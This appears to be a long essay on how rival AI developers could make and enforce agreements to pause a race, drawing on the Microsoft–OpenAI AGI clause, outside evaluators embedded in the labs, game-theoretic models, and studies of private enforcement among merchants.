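*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. The paper is about agreements between states, but two companies could use much of the same equipment. It concludes that governments could eventually verify compliance, but cautions that many of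 the tools have yet to be built or properly tested. A developer signing a pausing agreement now would therefore have to rely mainly on the methods that depend on people.

### Evaluators inside companies

An outsider who works inside a laboratory can witness and report facts that only the developer would otherwise know. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

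Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute those without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in a middle tier see less than METR but can publish on similar terms. Those in a lower tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports.

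OpenAI has moved more cautiously, signing agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. He hopes OpenAI will treat the arrangement as a first step.

These evaluators assess risk and report to the public, whereas a pausing agreement would need someone to certify to a rival that a developer has kept its promise. That could be a simpler task. If the agreement limited compute, the evaluator could tell the rival only whether the developer had stayed below the limit, without disclosing how it trained its models. METR's lack of access to model architecture need not matter, because an inspector can estimate compute from the chips used and how long they ran. The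 contract would have to give the evaluator access to every data centre, make its answer binding in court, and prevent the developer from redacting it.

Evaluators' independence is harder to arrange. The companies currently choose their evaluators, and Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Under a pausing agreement, the rival could choose the evaluator or at least have the right to approve the choice. A developer would probably resist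 letting a competitor's nominee into its offices, but might accept a nonprofit that both sides trusted.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

For nearly seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract under which Microsoft's rights would end at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed threshold. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. According to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defines AGI much as OpenAI's Charter does, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

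A judge would struggle to apply that definition. Lawyers could argue for years about which work is economically valuable, how much of it counts as "most", and whether a system that needs frequent human correction is highly autonomous. OpenAI said its own board would settle the question. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* reported in late 2023 that once the nonprofit's six directors decided a system was AGI, Microsoft's licence would not cover it. In Grossman and Hart's terms, one side controlled the gap in the contract. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that leaving such a question to a board was unusual but that he saw no legal obstacle. He foresaw a possible "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit could directly conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

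Microsoft seems to have accepted this because the risk seemed remote. The Information reports that its executives had few reservations in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft therefore gave up little when it signed, and a developer would give up little by signing the Windfall Clause for the same reason.

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI partly by profit in an undisclosed agreement. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report on documents that OpenAI gave its investors. According to the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition. OpenAI was losing money and did not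 expect an annual profit until 2029.

The profit test reportedly depended on the *ability* to generate $100 billion, which a company could claim years before earning anything and its partner could reasonably deny. An accountant could have applied the test if it had required $100 billion in the bank. The test also measured something different from the original idea. A system could outperform people at most work and still make little money because competitors had equally good ones. A much less capable product might earn $100 billion if enough people bought it.

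The disagreement became serious when the threshold no longer seemed remote. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get* summarises a report that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach that benchmark, and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. Each company's view of the science matched its commercial interest, so the other would have found it hard to accept even if it was sincere.

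In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's board would no longer make the final decision on whether AGI had been achieved. Under the terms published in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI did not say there who would appoint the experts or what standard of proof they would apply. If each company had named half the panel, the experts might have divided along the same lines as the companies.

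They also made the panel's decision matter less. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, including rights to models built after it. But if the panel verified a declaration of AGI, those rights would stop being exclusive, and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would no longer be the only one offering OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. OpenAI would also stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep through 2030. OpenAI therefore still had a reason to want an early declaration and Microsoft a reason to oppose one, but neither risked losing the whole partnership over the panel's decision.

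OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it has been achieved had not changed. Two months later the companies amended the contract again, at least the third revision since the start of 2025 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap.

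Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported this. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* relays the cap figure from a report by The Information, which Reuters could not immediately verify. If that figure is roughly right, a panel's opinion about the nature of intelligence could have moved billions of dollars from one company to the other.

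No panel ruled on a declaration and no court interpreted the clause, so the case doesn't show how a judge would have read it. But two rich companies with excellent lawyers tried a verbal definition, a profit figure and a panel of experts, and then chose dates and a sum of money, which any court can verify. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, part of Amazon's recent investment in OpenAI may also depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

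OpenAI had once presented the clause as leaving AGI to its nonprofit "and the rest of humanity". But the two companies were the only parties to the contract, so they could drop the clause without asking anyone else.

Developers in a pausing agreement would find it harder to replace AGI with calendar dates, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. Those companies were dividing money, and a different percentage can offset a payment that stops a year early or late. If developers pause on a fixed date and the danger arrives a year earlier, nothing in the contract makes up for it. The October 2025 terms contained one provision closer to what a pausing agreement would need. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute limits. OpenAI described those limits as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading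 models of the time, so they had no immediate effect. OpenAI did not mention the limits when it announced the April amendment.

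## Enforcement by reputation, bonds and private tribunals

A developer that cannot prove a rival's breach to a judge can still respond by racing too. If the two expect to face each other many times, fear of that response may keep them to their promise without a court. This is the best answer to Hobbes, who thought promises had little force without a power to compel people to keep them. Game theorists can say fairly exactly when this kind of deterrence works.

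### When repetition is enough

Suppose developers A and B play the original game once a year, with no fixed last year. Each holds back until the other races, and from then on races every year. Each discounts future payoffs by a factor δ per year, so a payoff of 1 next year is worth δ today.

A developer that breaks the agreement gains 2 in the first year, because it gets 5 instead of 3. It then loses 2 in every later year, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Those later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, and they outweigh or equal the gain when δ is at least one half:

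**repetition sustains restraint when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.**

A company that discounts the future at 10% a year has a δ of about 0.91, well above the threshold. If the lone racer's prize rises to 21, the threshold rises to 18/20, or 0.9, and the company's δ is only just above it. With a prize of 50, the threshold is 0.96, and the company's δ is too low.

The race may also end for good, because somebody wins it, a government stops it or the technology stalls. If that happens with probability h each year, next year's cooperation is worth less, and the effective discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − h). With δ at 0.95 and h at 10%, it is about 0.86, which is high enough to sustain cooperation when the prize is 5 but not when it is 21.

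Slow detection weakens enforcement in a similar way. If B needs two years to notice that A is racing, A gets the higher payoff twice, and the condition applies to δ² instead of δ. The threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.71 for a prize of 5, and from 0.9 to 0.95 for a prize of 21.

A threat of endless retaliation is also hard to believe, because retaliating costs the victim 2 a year too. After a breach, both developers would rather start again, for the same reason that they might cancel a contract. Traders do tend to forgive. Bernstein's study of the American cotton trade, *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, describes merchants who respond to a breach by refusing to deal for a set period or spreading a little gossip, and then cooperate again. For a prize of 5, two years of retaliation are enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.62. For a prize of 21, the cheater gains 18 and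 loses at most 2 a year, so even a patient company with a δ of 0.95 would have to expect thirteen years of retaliation to be deterred.

In theory, two developers who both know which year is the last should race from the start. Neither has anything to lose in the last year, so both race then. Since both will race in the last year anyway, neither has anything to lose in the year before, and so on back to the first year. In experiments, people cooperate for longer than this reasoning predicts. *Crowding out Citizenship* (Ostrom 2000) reports experiments in which people could contribute to a fund that benefited their whole group. When the announced length was 20 to 60 rounds, contributions mostly stayed between 30 and 50% of the possible amount and collapsed only very near the end.

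Even without a last year, repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Racing every year is also stable, because neither developer gains by being the only one to hold back. The two still need some way to settle on mutual restraint, which is the better outcome.

### Covenants in the laboratory

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation, tested how people keep agreements without government enforcement. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could talk, fine each other, or do both. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) reports the figures for these groups and for groups that chose their own rules.

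Groups of eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, which paid less per token as the group put more into it. The group earned most with 36 tokens in the resource, but players who cared only about their own earnings would be expected to put in 64 in total. Each player got either 10 or 25 tokens a round, and the temptation to overuse the resource was stronger with 25.

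| What players with 25 tokens could do | Share of maximum earnings |
|---|---|
| Invest without talking or fining | −3% |
| Talk before each later round | 62% |
| Pay a fee to fine another player | 39%, but the fees and fines cancelled the gain |
| Talk once, then fine | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Agree on their own limits and fines | 93% |

Standard theory predicted no improvement in any of these cases, because the game had a last round and nobody outside enforced the agreements, but talk alone helped a great deal. Players learned only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had cheated. Even so, a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to bring a cheat back into line. Talk worked less well as the temptation to cheat grew, with players breaking their agreements 5% of the time with 10 tokens and 13% of the time with 25.

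Fines were nearly useless when players could not talk, partly because some who had been fined took revenge on people they suspected. The four groups that wrote their own agreement did best, and their members broke it only 4% of the time. Two other groups had the same opportunity but did not agree on one, and earned 56% of the maximum. Since the groups chose whether to have an agreement, the four may have contained more cooperative people. But *Trust and the Law* (2022), a review of related experiments, also finds that rules adopted by a vote tend to increase cooperation, while rules imposed from outside tend to weaken people's motivation to trust.

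These experiments relied on the kind of outside enforcer that Hobbes thought agreements needed. When one player fined another, the experimenters deducted the fine from the offender's earnings, and the offender could not refuse to pay. The stakes were also tiny. With 25 tokens, each player would have earned 70 cents a round at the predicted level of overuse and 83 cents with perfect restraint.

### Merchants who avoid the courts

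Businesses often act as if the prospect of future deals were enough to make them keep their agreements. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin, for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). He found that businesses often planned deals loosely and settled disputes by telephone without mentioning the contract, since quoting clauses at customers might drive them away. Lawsuits were more likely once a relationship had ended, as when a manufacturer dropped a dealer. A developer about to win a race would be in much the same position, because it would no longer need its rivals' goodwill.

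Macaulay's companies could have sued, which may have led some of them to keep their agreements. McMillan and Woodruff (2000) used surveys of firms in Vietnam and five formerly communist European countries to study places where suing was harder. There, social networks and gossip partly took the place of courts.

The diamond trade even has its own legal system. In New York, dealers can make a binding sale with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche", a wish for luck and blessing. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes the Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. Applicants needed two years in the trade, and the club displayed their photographs for ten days so that members could object. Members agreed to take disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators, and the club could fine or expel those who went to court instead.

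Expulsion was a serious threat because the club's members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States. A dealer who lost a case could save his reputation by paying promptly, because the club then kept the judgment secret. The club also belonged to a worldwide federation of twenty exchanges that enforced each other's judgments as far as local law allowed.

According to Bernstein, diamond dealers disliked public courts because they were slow, calculated losses badly and might award nothing. She argues that dealers would often break their contracts if the trade relied on courts alone. But she concludes that private rules displace the law only where traders find it in their interest to follow them. That interest can disappear, and Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes how cheaper labour in India and direct sales by De Beers, then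 the largest diamond producer, have put the old network under pressure.

The American cotton trade has also moved almost all of its disputes from public courts to merchant tribunals. One reason, in Bernstein's account, is that American sales law makes leniency risky. If a mill accepts late deliveries a few times, a judge may conclude that the contract permits them. A pausing agreement with its own tribunal could avoid this problem by stating that overlooking one breach does not excuse the next.

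A club can also deter cheating that two traders could not deter alone. Suppose a trader gains 18 by cheating one partner, and cooperation with each partner is worth 2 a year. If only the victim retaliates, the trader keeps his word when his discount factor δ is at least 0.9. If ten partners all shun him, he loses 20 a year, and the threshold falls to about 0.47. A pause among several developers could work the same way only if a developer that cheated one of the others lost something valuable from all of them.

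The most famous example of such a boycott is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who shipped goods around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on distant agents, who could easily have stolen from them. The economic historian Avner Greif studied the traders' letters from the Cairo Geniza, a store of documents in a synagogue, and argued that they shared news of cheats and collectively refused to hire them. Klein (2008), in *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?*, summarises this as "a perfect example of order without law".

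The Maghribi traders may not be an example of enforcement without courts at all. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie re-examine the evidence and argue that none of Greif's cases shows that a coalition existed. They say that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce their agreements with agents, although some also belonged to a network of trusted associates. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that law played only a marginal role in long-distance trade, and that his critics relied partly on lawsuits unrelated to it. The dispute makes this case weak evidence that traders can do without courts. The wider literature also has a selection problem. It consists mainly of case studies of industry groups, as Richman's *Norms & Law* (2012) notes, and trades in which private enforcement failed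 are less likely to have left a system to study.

### What arbitrators need from courts

Arbitration suits a pausing agreement because the parties can choose somebody who understands computing, keep their secrets out of a public courtroom and get a decision in weeks. But they still need a court to seize the loser's property or force an unwilling witness to appear.

Most parties who lose an arbitration can expect a court to make them pay. Under the New York Convention of 1958, more than 170 countries have agreed to recognise and enforce foreign arbitral awards, with exceptions that include awards contrary to public policy. The diamond dealers' club depends on courts too. If a member who has agreed to arbitrate sues instead, the court will refuse to hear the case, so a dealer can't escape an unfavourable judgment by trying again in court.

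Ostracism seems to need less help from the state, because a club can expel a member without a judge. But it works only if the expelled member cannot come back and take the diamonds by force. Where the state does not protect people, they look for protection elsewhere, which Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) mention in *More Order with Less Law* as one explanation for the rise of the Mafia in Sicily. A collective boycott by competing developers may also be illegal.

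### Whether weak courts undermine trust

Reputation can reduce the damages a court must award to deter a breach. Suppose the prize is 21 and δ is only 0.8. A developer that races alone gains 18 at once and loses future cooperation worth 8, so reputation alone will not stop it. Expected damages need to cover only the remaining 10. If q, the chance that a breach ends in payment, is 0.25, damages of 40 are enough, compared with 72 if reputation had no effect.

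That calculation assumes that courts leave people's honesty unchanged. Bohnet and colleagues tested this on 154 subjects at Berkeley and Harvard. In each pair, the first player decided whether to offer a contract, and the second decided whether to perform it. If the first player offered no contract, each got 50 cents. If the second player performed the contract, each got $1.50. If he broke it, he got $2.50 and the first player got 20 cents, unless a random draw, standing in for a court, went against him. In that case he got $1.20 and the first player got $1.50.

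A breach had a 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 probability of being caught in the draw. At 0.9, breaking the contract paid the second player $1.33 on average, less than the $1.50 for performing it. At 0.5, a breach paid $1.85, so a selfish second player would break the contract. But the first player would still get 85 cents on average from a partner who cheated, more than without a contract, so she had no reason to care whether he was honest. At 0.1, a cheat would leave her with only 33 cents on average, so she should deal only with people she trusts. Honest people then get more contracts, and Bohnet and colleagues predicted that honesty would spread. They expected the middle level of enforcement, 0.5, to crowd out honesty.

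The results partly fit. In three opening rounds with random partners, 86% of pairs completed a contract when the probability of enforcement was 0.9, and 30% did when it was 0.5. All groups then played six rounds at 0.1. Second players performed 41% of the contracts offered in the first of these rounds and 77% in the last, which suggests that they became more trustworthy. But about half of the first players offered no contract in that last round, so only 38% of pairs completed one. The completion rate under the weak court was thus slightly higher than under the middling one and much lower than under the strong one.

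One group played with fixed partners instead, and reputation sustained their contracts almost to the end. All eight pairs completed a contract in the second-to-last round, but none did in the last.

The experiment's mechanism probably does not carry over to a pausing agreement, so a q of 0.25, which lies between the weak and the middling court, is probably less worrying than it looks. Honesty spreads in the experiment because people can refuse to deal with cheats, whereas a developer cannot choose its rivals. *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (2025), a newer experiment by Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, also complicates the earlier result. It varied both trust and enforcement and found that trust can matter more when enforcement is strong. The paper's explanation is that strong enforcement can make cooperation one of several stable outcomes, and people's beliefs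 about each other then help decide which one they reach.

### Hostages and deposits

A developer can hand over something valuable now and lose it if it breaks its promise, instead of relying on future cooperation. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson compared such arrangements to the exchange of hostages. For example, a supplier may hesitate to build a plant that is useful to only one buyer, so the buyer gives the supplier something to keep if the buyer cancels.

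Whoever holds a hostage may prefer to keep it. A supplier might provoke the buyer into cancelling, and a developer that held its rival's deposit might invent a breach. Williamson advises offering a hostage that the giver values highly and the holder values little. Cash is worth as much to the holder as to the giver, so the developers should arrange for forfeited money to go to a third party, ideally one that has no say in whether a breach took place.

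If a third party already holds the money, the victim no longer has to collect it. In the earlier example, this raises q from 0.25 to 0.42, and the amount needed to deter a lone racer falls from 8 to about 4.8. With a prize of 50, the amount falls from 188 to about 112. But the developer has to put up the deposit on the first day, when it may badly need the cash for chips and salaries, whereas it would pay damages only after a breach.

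Abramowicz and Ayres suggest that the party making the commitment could reduce its cost by selling the right to any money it forfeits. In their example, a dieter with $10,000 at stake has a 60% chance of failing, so an investor should pay him almost $6,000 for that right. He still loses $10,000 if he fails, so his incentive is unchanged. If a developer deposited $10 billion and investors thought it 90% likely to keep its promise, it could raise about $1 billion the same way.

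Its rival could also learn from the price. If the right sold for $5 billion, investors would be predicting an even chance of a breach. They would also have a strong reason to look for one, which might raise q further. But they would profit from causing a breach too, for instance by hiring away the staff who monitored compliance. Abramowicz and Ayers use the term "mutual commitment bonds" for cases where several parties each make such an arrangement with an outsider because each wants the others to be bound.

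A deposit depends on the courts in several ways. The bank has to repay the money only because a court will enforce its contract. If the depositor goes bankrupt, a court decides whether the depositor's creditors can claim the deposit. If the deposit is forfeited, a judge may treat the forfeiture as a penalty and order the holder to return some of the money.

Martimort and colleagues describe a milder version that construction companies use. A client who pays in advance risks that the builder will keep the money without doing the work, so the client may demand a bond that pays out if the builder defaults, or withhold most of the price until later. In their model, trade starts small and grows as the temptation to cheat falls. Rival developers could likewise begin with short pauses and modest deposits. This would give them time to learn about each other, but it would help little if the first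 serious breach could decide the race.

### Escrow run by a program

A smart contract is a program that holds assets and transfers them when its conditions are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single bank can refuse to pay. Each developer could deposit digital currency, which the program would return at the end of the pause or send to a charity after a breach.

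Unlike a legal contract, such a program could prevent the developers from releasing each other, if they left out any function for returning the deposits early. In the earlier example, each developer gained only 1 by cancelling the pause after the technical advance, so neither would give up a deposit of 24 to do it.

The program cannot detect what happens inside a data centre, so somebody has to report whether the developers kept their promise, and the developers could bribe that person. The developers might agree to require a monthly certificate from an inspector and to forfeit their deposits if none arrived, so that shutting the inspector out would not help them. But then an inspector could demand money for signing, and an honest mistake could cost a developer its whole deposit with no judge to correct it.

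The people who run a blockchain can also intervene. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. Most of the network adopted a change to the ledger that returned the money. If tens of billions of dollars depended on one disputed inspection, the losing developer would surely ask for similar help.

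Agreements enforced by code are also subject to the state. The value of a digital dollar depends on somebody's legal claim to real dollars, and the companies that issue such tokens can freeze them when authorities ask. A court can order an inspector to sign or not to sign, and jail one who refuses. If the agreement is illegal, the program may still carry it out, but the government can punish the companies that made it.

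### A race that one developer may win

Private enforcement has worked best in small groups whose members keep dealing with each other, can see what the others do and gain little from any single betrayal. On size, Ostrom quotes the economist Mancur Olson's view that self-interested people will act for their group only if it is "quite small" or if coercion or some other special device makes them. Frontier AI development meets this condition reasonably well, since only a few companies build the most capable models. But if those companies held back, newcomers would have more reason to enter, and they would not care about their reputation among the existing companies.

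A bigger problem is that developers have less need to keep dealing with one another than diamond dealers do. Diamond dealers regularly buy from and sell to each other, while developers earn most of their money from customers and investors, who may welcome a company that pulls ahead. Developers compete with each other for staff, chips and sales, and each could do quite well if the others disappeared.

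Their conduct is only partly visible. Everybody notices a new product, but a training run can go on for months before a rival hears of it. Like the two-year delay in the repeated game, this lets a cheater gain more before anyone responds.

The most serious obstacle is the size of the gain from cheating. A diamond dealer who steals a parcel gets one parcel and loses his livelihood. A developer that wins the race may gain more than cooperation could ever have given it, and the loser may have no way to punish it afterwards. If winning ends the game, the developer must compare the prize with the entire value of restraint, 3/(1 − δ). At a δ of 0.9 that is 30, so a prize of 50 is worth taking even though all cooperation stops. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the race will end anyway, restraint is worth only about 16.

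Reputation is much better suited to enforcing smaller duties in the same agreement, such as warning other developers about security flaws or reporting accidents during training. Flaws and accidents recur, and a developer that hid one accident would gain little and risk losing its rivals' warnings for years.

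## What fully enforceable contracts could achieve in a race

The failures described so far come from weak enforcement or from parties who change their minds. Suppose instead that courts spotted every breach at once, collected any sum a contract named, and enforced every clause as written, including a ban on later changes. Developers who wanted restraint could then bind themselves completely. Whether that would end a race would depend on what kind of promise they made and who signed it.

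### Promises that depend on other promises

No developer should promise to hold back regardless of what its rival does, because the rival could then race and leave it with 0. It would rather promise to hold back if its rival does, but conditional promises can easily conflict or leave the outcome undetermined. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each commit to copy the other's move, they could both cooperate or both defect, since either outcome is consistent with their commitments.

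The paper's solution is to make each side's commitment depend on the other's commitment rather than its behaviour. In its example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers always fight, while flexible ones cooperate with other flexible lawyers and fight everyone else. Since the lawyers know each other's type, every pairing has a definite outcome.

Developers A and B could each do the same with written instructions to an agent who controls their data centres. If both give the flexible instructions, both hold back and get 3. If A switches to anything else, B's agent races and A gets at most 1. Whatever B chooses, the flexible instructions are at least as good for A as any alternative. The two therefore reach mutual restraint in a single play, without the years of repeated dealing it takes to build a reputation.

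The commitment folk theorem extends this to every two-player game with a finite number of moves. With a rich enough set of conditional commitments, the players can reach any feasible average payoffs that give each at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Each player can still decline to commit and play the original game. In the developers' game, each can secure 1 by racing, so they can reach 3 each.

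Fully enforceable contracts could also achieve much less attractive outcomes. For example, the developers could agree to a lottery in which both restrain with probability 1/3 and A races alone with probability 2/3. A would then expect about 4.33 and B exactly 1. They could hold the lottery without anyone to run it. Each developer would secretly choose a number between 0 and 1, and the contract would add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If either developer picks its number at random, the result is also random, so neither can rig it.

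The theorem shows which outcomes binding commitments make possible, but it doesn't predict which one the parties will choose. It is still an equilibrium for both developers to race. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem of choosing an outcome to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the parties will usually settle on the same contract through ordinary conversation. That seems right for two developers who both want a pause, though they may argue for a long time about what kind of pause to adopt.

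Private information can also limit what contracts achieve. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers players who have private information, and finds that they can reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by misreporting what they know. A developer that secretly expects a breakthrough next month might therefore refuse a pause that would benefit it if its rival's estimates were right. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds commitments to disclose private information if the other side does too, which can restore efficient bargains under some conditions.

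### Side payments

One player's binding promises can also interfere with another's. In *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) let players make binding offers before a game starts to pay each other depending on what each of them does. They found that the result is not always efficient, even when everyone knows everything and contracts cost nothing to write.

The developers' game shows how this can happen. Suppose A and B each offer the other 2.1 for holding back.

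| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2.1, 2.9 |
| A races | 2.9, 2.1 | 1, 1 |

Restraint is now best for each whatever the other does, as it was with high enough damages. But A can do better by instead promising to return B's 2.1 if A earns it, which cancels B's offer, and to pay B 1.1 if B holds back while A races.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
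| A races | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

A now races whatever B does, and B holds back because that gives it 1.1, while racing would give it 1. A's payoff has risen from 3 to 3.9, but the total has fallen from 6 to 5. B could do the same to A. Each can get nearly 4 this way, whatever offer the other has fixed. Mutual restraint gives them only 6 in total, so under any pair of fixed offers that leads to it, at least one of them would gain by changing its own offer.

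B's mistake was to make an offer that held no matter what A offered in return. A single agreement that is void unless both sign the same text avoids this, because A cannot hold B to its promise while changing its own. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that players can sustain more efficient outcomes when they make offers in turn than when they make them simultaneously. Developers who wanted a pause would also need to forbid separate deals on the same subject, since a court that enforced every contract would enforce those too.

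### Threats

A court that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Suppose A could publish its models for anyone to copy, which would leave both developers with 0. A would never choose to do this, because racing gives it at least 1. But A could sign an irrevocable contract with a third party that requires A to publish unless B stands aside and lets A race. B would then get 0 instead of 1 if it refused, so it should accept a payment of 0.1 to stand aside, leaving A with 4.9.

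A's contract works like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's story, and it rewards whoever commits first. If each developer signs such a contract before learning of the other's, both may have to publish. Real courts would probably refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce a contract like A's. That refusal would protect B, so developers who want restraint have some reason to welcome limits on what courts enforce.

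### Developers that have not signed

The largest gap in a perfectly enforced contract is that it binds only its parties, a rule lawyers call privity. Suppose a third developer, C, joins the game.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B restrain, C races | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All three restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If A and B sign a contract that binds them at once, C gets 5 by staying out and only 3 by joining. A and B can foresee that C will stay out, so they will not sign. If they did sign, perfect enforcement would only hurt them, because it would hold them to a promise that leaves them with nothing.

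An entry-into-force clause changes C's choice. Under this clause, the contract binds nobody until all three have signed. If C refuses, all three race and C gets 1. If C signs, all three restrain and it gets 3. A and B can sign first without risk, because their signatures have no effect until C signs.

The clause works because the agreement needs every signature. If any two of the three could bring it into force, each developer would hope to be the one left out. But requiring all three signatures gives each developer a veto. C could demand a share of what A and B gain from the pause, up to nearly 4 in total. With perfect courts, it could make the demand believable by binding itself to refuse anything less. A single holdout can also block an agreement for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it.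 Several have not, so it has never entered into force.

An entry-into-force clause can't help with a developer that doesn't exist yet. Once A, B and C have signed and stopped, a fourth company can race alone and get 5 while they get 0. Under privity it owes them nothing, because it isn't a party to their contract. Kalai and colleagues say their theorem also holds for more than two players, provided the others can coordinate to punish one who deviates. But in their model everyone is present when the players commit, so it doesn't cover a company that enters later.

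The three companies could agree that their duties lapse if an outsider starts to race, and give newcomers a right to join. A newcomer that would have an equal share of the market then faces the same choice as C, between 3 and 1. But a small start-up with few customers to serve in the meantime might value a pause at only 0.5, and would then prefer an open race worth 1. The others could pay it to join, but that would give somebody else a reason to found a laboratory. If the clause took effect, it would protect the three companies by ending the pause.

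The law offers a few ways round privity, none of them very promising:

- **Luring a party away.** After the singer Johanna Wagner broke her promise to one theatre, its manager sued the rival who had tempted her. In *Lumley v Gye* (1853), an English court held that a person who knowingly persuades someone to break a contract can be liable for it. A newcomer that paid A to break the pause could face such a claim, but one that simply built its own model could not.
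- **Buying the assets.** In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), a promise to keep the garden in London's Leicester Square as a garden bound a later buyer who had known of it. Courts have been reluctant to extend this rule from land to goods, so a company that bought A's chips would probably be free to use them. A would have to promise to sell only to buyers who joined the agreement.
- **Hiring the staff.** The people most able to start a fourth laboratory already work for the first three. The developers might ask them to promise not to work for a competitor during a pause, but California law voids almost all such promises by employees.

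The signatories might do better to contract with suppliers. If the makers of the most advanced chips agreed to sell only to companies that had joined the pause, a newcomer would struggle to race. Competition authorities would examine such an agreement closely.

### What the race models assume

Several researchers have built more detailed models of the race than the game with payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume about enforcement.

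The best-known model of a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). Each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, with more safety meaning less speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety level builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. The model has no contracts, and each team chooses only once.

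Suppose everyone can see that the leader's skill exceeds its rival's by 0.2, and that the rival regards losing as no better than a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win by choosing anything below 0.3. The leader can be sure of winning only if it lowers its safety level to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the rival valued the leader's safe success half as much as its own, the leader could choose 0.4 and still be sure of winning. Two teams with equal skill would both choose a safety level of zero.

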